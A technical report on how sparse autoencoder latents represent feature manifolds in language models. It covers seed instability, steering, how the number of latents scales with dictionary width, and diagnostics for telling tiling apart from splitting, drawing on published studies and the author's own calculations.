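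Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs learned different latents on the same manifold. They compared the SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the best overall matching between two sets. The latents' directions matched poorly, and their activations on random text matched only slightly better. But when the comparison was limited to points on one manifold, the activations of different SAEs arranged those points in very similar ways. They take this as a sign that the geometry is stable across SAEs and the latents are not. This result is useful for recovering manifolds from an SAE, but good reconstruction nearly guarantees it, because two SAEs that both reconstruct a ring accurately must both keep neighbouring points close together.

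### Ten latents for 150 character counts

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of how latents divide a manifold. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens with no lengths attached.

The dictionary had ten million latents and came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of these latents tracked the character count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. For most counts, two latents were active.

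They then averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. When they replaced the part of the activation vector in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place, so the model uses this curve.

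Capture would take 12 latents, a positive and a negative axis for each of six dimensions, and as many as six would fire at once. Local latents cover the curve with only ten, of which two or three fire at a time. The number of latents on a manifold therefore doesn't show whether an SAE tiles it, at least for a curve that bends through many dimensions. The result also fits the earlier argument that a rippled curve favors local latents even when a smooth sphere with varying intensity doesn't.

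Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same structure. They needed the latents to find it. They had first tried to work without them and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. But describing the structure with latents was needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax".

This pattern isn't universal. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found curves tiled by local latents for quantities the model could read from the token itself. Quantities it had to gather from several positions or extract from meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Character count is gathered across a line, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's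 curve is an exception to their rule, perhaps because line breaks are common in training text.

### Whether manifolds explain unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that their account explains several disappointing results about SAEs, including that training the same SAE twice gives different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that just 30% of the latents were shared between runs for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. If a manifold has many equally good sets of axes or tilings, each run may learn a different one.

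The closest test is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds. It counted a latent as recovered in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were recovered in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. But as a group, the rarely recovered latents spanned much the same subspace in every run, as we'd expect if each run learned different axes for the same region.

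Two of their other results support this. The unstable share rose from 5% at $k = 32$ to 12% at $k = 80$, which is consistent with the idea that a looser budget leaves more freedom. When they placed 20 synthetic features in a shared plane alongside 80 ordinary ones, SAEs recovered the ordinary features reliably but found different latents for the 20 in the plane each time.

Whether feature manifolds are the cause is much less clear. The shared region has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of GPT-2's 768, far too many for one manifold, though it could contain many manifolds. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mostly concern surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and parts of words, and removing these latents hardly affects reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report whether latents on known manifolds, such as years or colours, are unusually unstable.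 They also caution that their evidence doesn't show every unstable latent arises from a choice of axes.

Simple geometry counts against small manifolds in particular as an explanation for the instability. The matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If four latents are evenly spaced in the plane of a circle, every direction in that plane is within 45° of one of them. Every latent from the first run therefore has a match however far a second run rotates its latents around the circle, so two runs could tile a circle quite differently and still count as perfectly stable. On an ordinary sphere, latents along the positive and negative axes can leave some directions as far as 55° from the nearest latent, so features with three or more dimensions could contribute to the instability.

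Instability also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had under 1% unstable latents, even though the L1 penalty, unlike TopK, directly rewards tiling. If arbitrary tilings caused the instability, these SAEs should have many unstable latents. A more likely cause is that TopK does not favor any one of the many sets of directions that reconstruct equally well. This supports Bhalla and colleagues' point about equivalent axes more than their point about equivalent tilings.

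A manifold does not necessarily have many equivalent tilings. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve into very similar ranges, and they suspect that the start of the line fixes where those ranges fall. A ring has no starting point, so its tiling can rotate freely, but years, ages and temperatures have ends or favoured regions that could fix a tiling in the same way.

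Limited training data is another source of instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK design, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference. But more data doesn't remove the problem, since the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

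### Whether manifolds explain weak steering

The second disappointing result concerns steering, which means changing a model's output by raising a latent's activation. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, showed that simple approaches such as prompting beat SAE latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a single latent covers only a patch of a curved manifold, so steering with it moves the activation vector off the manifold.

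Steering by one latent changes a feature's intensity along with its value, unless the researcher also turns off the latents for the old value. If a researcher starts from a point on a circle of radius 1 and adds more and more of a latent that points 90° away, the point's distance from the centre has doubled by the time it has turned 60°, and it never reaches 90°. Wurgaft and colleagues found that following the curve gave more natural outputs than following a straight line, which is consistent with this. But their straight lines ran between average activation vectors for two values, and their experiments didn't use SAE latents.

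Other work has improved steering without considering geometry. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a way to select latents by their effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled SAE scores on the benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents using user tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. Single latents then steered nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning, though prompting was still better.

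Much of the original weakness therefore came from using the wrong latents, which *AxBench* partly attributed to poor labels. This doesn't refute the geometric explanation, because the benchmark wasn't designed to test it. Its typical target is a topic such as baseball, which may well be a single direction. A proper test would steer a model from one year or temperature to another, once with a single latent and once along the curve, and compare the outputs.

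### Why two widths can't settle the scaling question

Bhalla and colleagues' results show how latents divide up a manifold in SAEs of ordinary size, but we can't infer from them how the number of latents per manifold grows with width. The study has only two widths, one double the other, and the published curve averages over both. The stated 85% cutoff excludes nine of the 25 SAEs, including all the wide TopK and BatchTopK ones. That leaves one JumpReLU pair and two Matryoshka pairs that differ only in width.

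A single doubling would be hard to interpret even with more pairs. The next table gives original calculations from the allocation model for a common manifold in a wide dictionary, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

| | Latents on the manifold when width doubles | When width grows 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | no change | no change |
| Tiling, β = 2 (benign) | 1.4 times as many | 8 times |
| Tiling, β = 1 (benign) | 1.7 times as many | 23 times |
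| Tiling, β = 0.05 (pathological) | 2 times as many | 64 times |

Doubling the dictionary once might separate capture from tiling, but distinguishing 1.7 from 2 would require very precise counts. Dilution makes counting harder, because someone has to decide when a latent with a small, overlapping response belongs to the manifold.

The wider SAEs may also need more training. At the same $k$, the wide TopK and BatchTopK SAEs explained slightly less variance than the narrow ones, for example 84.8% compared with 86.1% for TopK at $k = 128$. A fully trained SAE should do at least as well with twice the latents. If the wide SAEs hadn't finished learning, their latents could still have been moving between features.

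*The Geometric Wall* uses a larger set of 844 SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, but it relates width to reconstruction error and doesn't count latents on individual manifolds.

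## Which scaling regime real models are in

In the allocation model, a wider dictionary keeps finding new features at a steady rate if α is below β, but the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero if α is above β. Researchers have only indirect estimates of either exponent, and the best-known estimate of α contains an error that changes what it implies.

### Estimating α from how often latents fire

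Alpha describes how quickly feature frequencies fall with rank, but nobody has a list of a real network's features, so Michaud and colleagues used latents as a stand-in, from SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They sorted the latents by how often they fire and measured the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was -0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and -0.57 for one with 32,000.

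The paper estimates that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature, but that doesn't follow from its definition of α. It defines α by $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, and the two measurements give α values of -0.26 and -0.43. The published range looks like the magnitude of the slope, without the 1 subtracted.

A negative α measured between ranks 100 and 10,000 is weak evidence for the benign regime. If that slope held at all ranks, α would be below β, which is positive, and the allocation model would have 30% to 46% of latents finding new features even at β = 0.05. But a negative α can't describe an endless list of features. The frequencies add up to the average number of features active on one input, and with α below zero that sum grows without limit as the list gets longer. Either the list ends or the curve steepens among the rarer features.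 The regime depends on these rarer features because a wider dictionary would find them next, and the measured slope provides little information about them.

Another measurement does show the curve steepening. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the middle of the range, the slopes were between -1.00 and -1.20, so α would be between 0 and 0.2. Among the rarest latents, frequency fell much faster. However, Peter and Søgaard counted firings on only 100,000 tokens, so they could barely detect a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens.

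Peter and Søgaard also ranked latents by their average squared activation, which may be closer to the quantity in the model because the training loss depends on a feature's size as well as its frequency. The slopes for this ranking ranged from -1.03 to -1.27, which gives an α of 0.03 to 0.27.

For images, *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports exponents of 1.20 to 2.32 across seven collections, or an α between 0.2 and 1.3. These figures are hard to compare with the others because they are based on the number of images in which a latent fires, not the number of patches. The collections are also narrow, and many latents in a general dictionary would rarely fire on pictures of only birds or cars, which makes the curve steeper.

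Michaud and colleagues also estimate α without using SAEs, though they call this estimate highly speculative. If features are the quanta of the earlier theory about whole networks, α should equal the exponent with which a language model's loss falls as the model gains parameters. Two published measurements of that exponent are 0.07 and 0.34.

### How tiling changes the frequency curve

All the estimates from latents assume one latent per feature, which is exactly what tiling would violate. Suppose that $n_i$ latents divide feature $i$ into equally common patches that don't overlap. Each latent then fires on a share $p_i/n_i$ of inputs. With the allocation that the model predicts, this becomes

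$$\frac{p_i}{n_i} \propto p_i^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

At β = 0.05 the exponent is 1/21. If one feature is a thousand times more common than another, each of its latents fires only about 1.4 times as often, because its inputs are split among many more latents. Those latents also take up many consecutive ranks, all at about the same frequency. Both effects flatten the start of the curve.

The next table shows the average slope a researcher would find between ranks 100 and 10,000 if α were 0.5, which means a slope of -1.5 for the features themselves. The values were calculated for this report.

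| | Slope with 16,384 latents | Slope with 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| Tiling, β = 2 | -1.6 | -1.6 |
| Tiling, β = 1 | -1.1 | -0.8 |
| Tiling, β = 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.2 |
| Tiling, β = 0.05 | about 0 | 0 |

The Gemma Scope slopes fall between the rows for β = 1 and β = 0.5. So we can't tell from the slope alone whether an SAE has a slope of -0.57 because α is negative, or because α is 0.5 and the SAE tiles its common features.

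The difference between the two widths is a weak hint of tiling. If each latent stood for one feature and the SAEs found the most common features first, the top 10,000 latents, and therefore the slope, would be the same in both dictionaries. With tiling, the wider dictionary would have the shallower slope, as it does in Gemma Scope. Peter and Søgaard also found slightly shallower slopes in their wider SAEs. However, rank 10,000 is much closer to the steep end of the curve in a dictionary of 16,000 than in one of 32,000, which could produce the same difference without tiling.

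The last row is more informative. At β = 0.05, the four most common features would fill the first 10,000 ranks in the narrower dictionary, and a single feature would fill them in the wider one. Their latents would all fire about equally often, so the curve would be almost flat, but none of the measured curves is that flat. This is evidence against the most extreme version of pathological scaling, but it isn't decisive, because real data don't cover a manifold evenly. Latents in regions with more data would fire more often than the others, which would give the curve some slope.

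Michaud and colleagues point out other distortions besides tiling. In feature absorption, a latent for something specific fires on some inputs in place of a more general latent that should fire, which makes the general feature look rarer than it is. Latents for combinations of features add entries to the ranking that match no single feature.

### Which feature dimensions would be pathological

Measuring β for a real feature would take a series of well-trained dictionaries and the loss on that feature in each. Without these measurements, β has to come from theory. Under the geometric rate for tiling a sphere, β is $2/D$, where $D$ is the feature's intrinsic dimension, so scaling is pathological when $D$ is greater than $2/\alpha$. The table applies this rule to each estimate of α. No source combines the rule with these estimates, so the results are this report's own inference.

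| Estimate of α | Value | Pathological if D is above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope firing frequencies, using the definition of α | -0.43 to -0.26 | never |
| The same slopes as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 3 to 4 |
| TopK firing frequencies | 0 to 0.2 | 10, or never |
| TopK squared activations | 0.03 to 0.27 | 7 to 67 |
| Vision SAE, counted by image | 0.2 to 1.3 | 1.5 to 10 |
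| Language-model scaling laws | 0.07 to 0.34 | 6 to 29 |

Correcting the slip therefore matters a lot. With an α of 0.5 to 0.7, a feature with four or five intrinsic dimensions might cause trouble. With the other estimates for language models, the feature would need at least six dimensions, and perhaps dozens. The known manifolds in language models have one or two dimensions. However, one common manifold above the limit would be enough to cause trouble, since a single feature can absorb most of a dictionary. The rule applies only if the SAE tiles the feature instead of stopping at a set of axes.

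The scaling of reconstruction error gives a rough check of the regime, because its exponent in the allocation model is the smaller of α and β. At $k = 50$, Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives an exponent of 0.18, and *The Geometric Wall* reports values within about 0.03 of that for Gemma 2 at the same relative depth. If the smaller exponent is α, the dictionaries are in the benign regime. If it is β, then $2/D$ is 0.18 and the tiled features have about 11 intrinsic dimensions. The benign regime seems more likely because nobody has identified a feature like that in a language model, although an 11-dimensional shape would be very hard to recognise in a plot.

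The check depends on the rule that links β to dimension, which has some experimental support. *The Geometric Wall* describes TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and widths from 256 to 4,096, trained on 150 synthetic manifolds with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and varying curvature. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature alone explained 9%. The flat manifolds were an exception because the SAEs reconstructed them almost perfectly. The 32 active latents were enough to cover the axes of a flat manifold, which had at most 16 dimensions. Curved manifolds bend through more dimensions than they have coordinates, so only they left error that extra width could reduce.

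### What a wider dictionary adds to a narrower one

Researchers can also compare two dictionaries to see what the extra latents in the larger one represent, instead of estimating exponents. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann and Leask did this with eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Pythia-410M, another small open model. All ten used a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

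A latent in the wider SAE counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any direction in the narrower SAE was 0.7 or less. Otherwise it was assumed to restate something the narrower SAE already had. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel and 879 were restatements. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and the 768-latent SAE had no similar latent.

Bussmann and Leask then added each of these latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time. Adding a novel latent lowered the reconstruction error in 628 cases and raised it in 29. Adding a restatement raised it in 598 cases, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. When they instead replaced the smaller SAE's latents with the restatements that resembled them, most swaps slightly increased the error but reduced the number of active latents. An L1 penalty favors this reduction,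 whether the new latents split a group of discrete features or tile a continuous one.

Bussmann and Leask also built combined dictionaries. They started with the 768-latent SAE and added the novel latents from each wider SAE in turn, comparing every candidate with all the latents collected so far. The combined dictionaries had 1,425, 10,485 and 40,214 latents at successive stages. The shares below are this report's own calculations from those sizes, and they assume that the stages ended with the SAEs of 1,536, 12,288 and 49,152 latents.

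| Widths of the SAEs added | Latents compared | Novel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

The share of novel latents hardly changes over this range. In the pathological regime with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the share of latents that find new features should fall to well under half its starting value. If every novel latent represented a new feature, the nearly constant share would be good evidence that GPT-2 dictionaries scale benignly.

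The similarity test is weakest for high-dimensional manifolds, which are the ones that could cause pathological scaling. Only seven directions at least 46° apart (a cosine of 0.7) fit around a circle, and about 20 fit on an ordinary sphere, so the test would classify fine tiling of those shapes as restatement. In eight dimensions, at least 240 directions fit even at a spacing of 60°, so many tiles on a high-dimensional manifold would count as novel. Adding such a tile to the smaller SAE would also lower the error, so the second test wouldn't detect the tiling either.

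The test can also count one feature several times. If ten latents in a wider SAE lie on a manifold that the earlier dictionary had no latents for, all ten count as novel, because Bussmann and Leask compared them with the earlier dictionary and not with each other.

Some novelty might come from random variation between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found so few latents in common between seeds that a second SAE of the same width could also appear to contain many novel latents. Stitching two SAEs of equal width would control for this. Random variation may be a smaller problem here than in most studies, since Gerasimov and colleagues found very few unstable latents in L1 SAEs for GPT-2.

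Stitching distinguishes new directions from familiar ones, but not tiling from ordinary splitting. The weekdays, the one known ring in these dictionaries, could be a case of either. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE becomes separate latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE, alongside some latents for several days. That would be tiling if the ring is continuous. If weekdays are seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues argue, it is ordinary splitting and should stop at seven.

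### Latents for combinations

In a follow-up study, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the stitching on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents and a looser threshold of 0.4. Some latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents in the narrower one, which splitting alone can't explain.

For example, an SAE needs only six latents to represent three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one per input. This lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any information.

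To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, and a few less obvious things, such as words starting with a capital E. Its directions were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

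Tiles could show up in this analysis too. A latent halfway between two perpendicular axes of a circle has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so it resembles two latents of a narrower dictionary and can be decomposed into them. The Einstein latent is presumably not a point on a continuous shape, but the method can't distinguish the two cases from the directions alone. The analysis does add a third explanation for latents that aren't new, besides splitting and tiling.

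### Whether common concepts come first

The allocation model assumes that SAEs find features roughly in order of frequency. Anthropic tested something close to this in 2024 on its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, using groups of related concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises the result as showing that how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. Leask and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as evidence that some chemical elements had latents in a larger dictionary but not in a smaller one.

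This supports the assumption, but both regimes predict it. What could differ is how fast the frequency of the rarest feature found, $p_F$, falls as the dictionary grows. The allocation model gives

$$p_F \propto N^{-(1+\alpha)} \ \text{(benign)}, \qquad p_F \propto N^{-(1+\beta)} \ \text{(pathological)}$$

In each case the exponent is 1 plus the smaller of α and β. If the required frequency falls slightly faster than $1/N$, either α or β could be the smaller one, which is the same ambiguity as with the loss. Counting the chemical elements that have latents also can't show how many latents are tiling something else.

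$N$ also has to count only working latents. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million latents in Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary were alive, meaning they had fired at least once in 10 million tokens. In their own 16-million-latent SAE, only 7% were dead, but without countermeasures they saw up to 90%. Someone who compares dictionaries by nominal width could easily mistake dead latents for a slowdown in discovery.

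### The error that extra width doesn't remove

Another approach is to study the error that remains in wider SAEs. If an SAE simply lacks some features, its error on an input should be roughly the sum of the missing features' directions, and a linear function of the activation vector should predict much of it. Engels and colleagues used this idea to split the error into a linear part, which such a function can predict, and a nonlinear remainder.

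In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear part of the SAE error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed sparsity, while the linear part shrank. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. The researchers suspect the linear part contains features the SAE has yet to learn, while the nonlinear part mostly contains something else. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one 16,000-latent dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly less interpretable. Choosing latent activations with a slower, more accurate procedure reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

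Wider dictionaries seem to keep finding missing features, but the pathological regime would produce much the same result. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a 64-fold increase in width would cut the loss from missing features by 77% and the loss from manifolds already found by only 19%. A benign dictionary with an irreducible floor would also show one part of the loss falling while another stayed the same.

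The two explanations differ in whether the persistent part of the error falls slowly or not at all as the dictionary grows. If it stays completely flat at a fixed sparsity, extra latents do not reduce it, so the training objective does not favor using them to tile it. A decline of 19% would be enough for training to assign most of the dictionary to it. Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at matching sparsities to rule out such a small decline, and Engels and colleagues had to interpolate between them.

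Curvature may account for part of the floor. In the synthetic experiments in *The Geometric Wall*, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. Among the six Gemma layers with enough widths to estimate a floor, the floor was higher where the activations were more curved and had higher intrinsic dimension. Neither study examined which latents represented which feature, so the results don't distinguish tiling from splitting. The amount of training also differed across widths in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which could distort the trend in either direction.

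### Newer experiments with width

More recent studies have varied width for other purposes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses small networks that solve parity puzzles, where the task limits the number of meaningful features. The SAEs had between half and 16 times as many latents as the network's 64 hidden neurons. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew, but at 0.01 it kept rising. The puzzles consist of separate bits, so the extra latents are presumably splitting discrete features and not tiling manifolds. The experiment therefore separates splitting from tiling by design, though only in a toy setting. It also shows that a weak L1 penalty can keep the count rising with width, so a rising count isn't evidence of manifolds.

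In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught facts about invented authors to Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT-2. They then trained ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on these models. They tried to remove one author at a time by suppressing the latents that fired more for that author than for the others, and measured how much more this harmed answers about that author than answers about the others.

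| Model | Selectivity with 4K latents | Selectivity with 64K latents | Overlap with 4K latents | Overlap with 64K latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Overlap here is the share of active latents that fire both for the target author and for the others. In the larger models, extra width clearly made the latents more specific. New features, splitting and tiling could all have this effect, and Hatua and colleagues did not try to distinguish them. Tiling is the least likely of the three, because invented authors are separate items with no obvious continuous order. In GPT-2 Small, using sixteen times as many latents left the overlap unchanged and slightly reduced the selectivity, so the extra latents did not help to tell the authors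 apart.

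## How tiling can be diagnosed

Error curves and counts of new latents cannot distinguish tiling from ordinary splitting, so a researcher has to examine the latents' directions, which inputs activate them, and which of them fire together. Each of these checks detects some kinds of tiling and misses others. Fine tiling of a high-dimensional manifold would harm scaling the most and is also the hardest kind to detect.

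### Directions that nearly coincide

The simplest check uses only the decoder. For each latent, the researcher finds the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of any other latent. When an SAE crowds many latents onto a circle, neighbouring latents point in almost the same direction, so many latents should have a highest similarity close to 1.

Michaud and colleagues ran this check on Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. By an original estimate, random directions would give values of about 0.1 for 262,000 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The real values were much higher, but few were extreme. Some SAEs had a small bump at the top, with 10 to 100 latents above 0.97. The team examined this bump in only one SAE, which had 262,000 latents. Each latent in the bump had a dead nearest neighbour, which never fired in more than 250 million tokens and so can't be covering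 a patch of a manifold.

Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation, but they wonder whether the SAE began to tile some manifold during training and then lost one latent of each pair when the two got too close, because losing one lowers the number of active latents.

They got a different result on InceptionV1, an older image classifier. They trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 7,680 latents on one of its layers, and a meaningful fraction of the latents had a near-identical neighbour. These could be tiles or plain duplicates. Two identical latents that each supply half of an activation incur the same L1 penalty as one latent that supplies all of it, so the penalty does little to remove the copy. Checking the activations would help to tell the two apart, since duplicates fire on the same inputs and tiles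 fire on different, partly overlapping ones.

The Gemma result is good evidence against dense tiling of circles and other simple shapes. It is much weaker evidence against dense tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, because tiles there have far more room to spread out. The next table, calculated for this report, gives the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours when latents cover a shape as evenly as possible.

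| Latents on the manifold | Circle | Ordinary sphere | Sphere in eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | above 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | about 0.8 |
| 262,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Halving the spacing on the eight-dimensional sphere takes 128 times as many latents. Even if every latent in the Gemma SAE tiled one such sphere evenly, no pair would have a similarity above 0.97, though uneven tiling would bring some pairs closer. Only features with several dimensions seem able to cause pathological scaling, and these are the features whose tiling a search for near-duplicates is least able to detect.

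Dalili and Mahdavi looked at clusters of directions instead of pairs, in published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For Mistral 7B, they linked any two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. For every cluster of more than three latents, they counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among its directions, then divided the number of latents by that count. The median was 1.67 latents per component for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2.

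For comparison, 24 latents on a circle would score 12. A cluster whose directions are all equally far apart, with no shared subspace, would score about 1.3 because of the 80% cutoff. So the typical cluster is somewhat redundant, but far less so than a finely tiled circle. The median can't rule out pathological scaling, though, because a single manifold could take up most of a dictionary and still count as only one cluster among many.

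### How many latents fire on a manifold, and how widely

If a researcher already knows a manifold and has inputs that lie on it, the activations are more informative than the directions. Bhalla and colleagues used two activation-based measures on their synthetic mixtures.

Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the inputs where the manifold is active. The count excludes the weakest tenth of each latent's activations and any latent that fires on fewer than 30 inputs. Receptive-field spread measures how much of the manifold a typical latent covers. It is the median, across all counted latents, of the average distance between the points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. A value near 0 means that latents cover small patches, and a value of 1 means that they fire everywhere on the manifold.

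The values below are original calculations for the circle used earlier to illustrate capture, dilution and shattering. They leave out the trimming of weak activations.

| | Share of the circle on which each latent fires | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, 4 latents | 50% | 4 | 0.73 |
| Dilution, 24 latents | 33% | 24 | 0.52 |
| Shattering, 24 latents | 4% | 0 | 0.07, if counted |

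The last row shows that support size fails when tiles are small, because each tile falls below the 10% cutoff and no latents are counted. With the trimming included, a latent has to fire on about 11% of the inputs, so the count cannot exceed nine times the average number of latents active at one point. As dictionaries get wider, the count could rise and then collapse while the tiling gets steadily finer.

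In the benchmark, the 10% cutoff excludes latents that belong to a different manifold. Each input combines four of 48 manifolds, so when one manifold is active, any other is active only about 6% of the time. In a language model, many unrelated latents fire on more than 10% of inputs, and no single cutoff would remove them while keeping small tiles.

Both measures work best for dilution, where many latents fire at every point, and in the synthetic tests they tracked the shift from capture to dilution as $k$ grew. Spread alone can also mislead. The latents that fire on all years with the same final digit have a wide spread, much like an axis, even if they only respond to the last token. A tuning curve would show the repeating pattern.

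### Which latents fire together

Co-activation can reveal an unknown manifold. Many latents fire together when they serve as axes, but distant latents never do when they serve as tiles. Correlation alone is an unreliable measure of these relations, because two latents may be correlated only through a third, or because both depend on the topic of the text.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnetic spins. Let $s_i$ be +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability whose logarithm is

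$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\, s_j\, J_{ij}$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ fire together more often than chance, given the states of all the other latents, and negative if they fire together less often than chance. A coupling of zero means neither latent carries information about the other once the rest are known.

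To summarise a group $G$ of latents, the researchers average the signs of its couplings and call the result signed cohesion. If $P_+$ of the group's pairs have a positive coupling and $P_-$ have a negative one, it equals

$$\rho(G) = \frac{P_+ - P_-}{|G|\,(|G|-1)/2}$$

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the feature dimension | mostly positive | close to +1 |
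| Shattering | much larger | mostly negative | close to −1 |
| Dilution | much larger | mixed | in between |

An ordinary SAE can't match the first row exactly, because its activations are never negative. On a circle with latents pointing right, left, up and down, "right" never fires with "left", nor "up" with "down". Two of the six couplings are therefore negative, and $\rho$ is only 1/3. For $2d_i$ latents in general, an original calculation gives

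$$\rho = \frac{2d_i - 3}{2d_i - 1}$$

which reaches 0.87 for an eight-dimensional feature. A compact solution for a circle could thus pass for dilution, and the size of the group is the better clue.

The second row has the opposite weakness, because separate categories also rarely occur together. Latents for dog breeds would have negative couplings like those of shattered tiles, though no continuous shape connects the breeds. Unlike the breeds, tiles have an order in which each overlaps a little with its neighbours, but averaging the signs discards this information.

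To find groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on many inputs.
2. Fit the fields and couplings by predicting each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty on the couplings.
3. Divide the latents into groups with strong couplings inside them, whether positive or negative, using a standard method for finding communities in networks.
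4. Keep a group if its activations vary mainly along a few principal components.

On the synthetic data, decoding the activations of one group at a time reproduced the topology of all eight types of shape. To test the couplings on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of three known manifolds (colour, weekday and temperature) and tried five ways of scoring whether two latents belong together:

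- the cosine similarity of their directions
- the probability that one fires when the other does
- the correlation between their activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with what chance predicts
- Ising couplings

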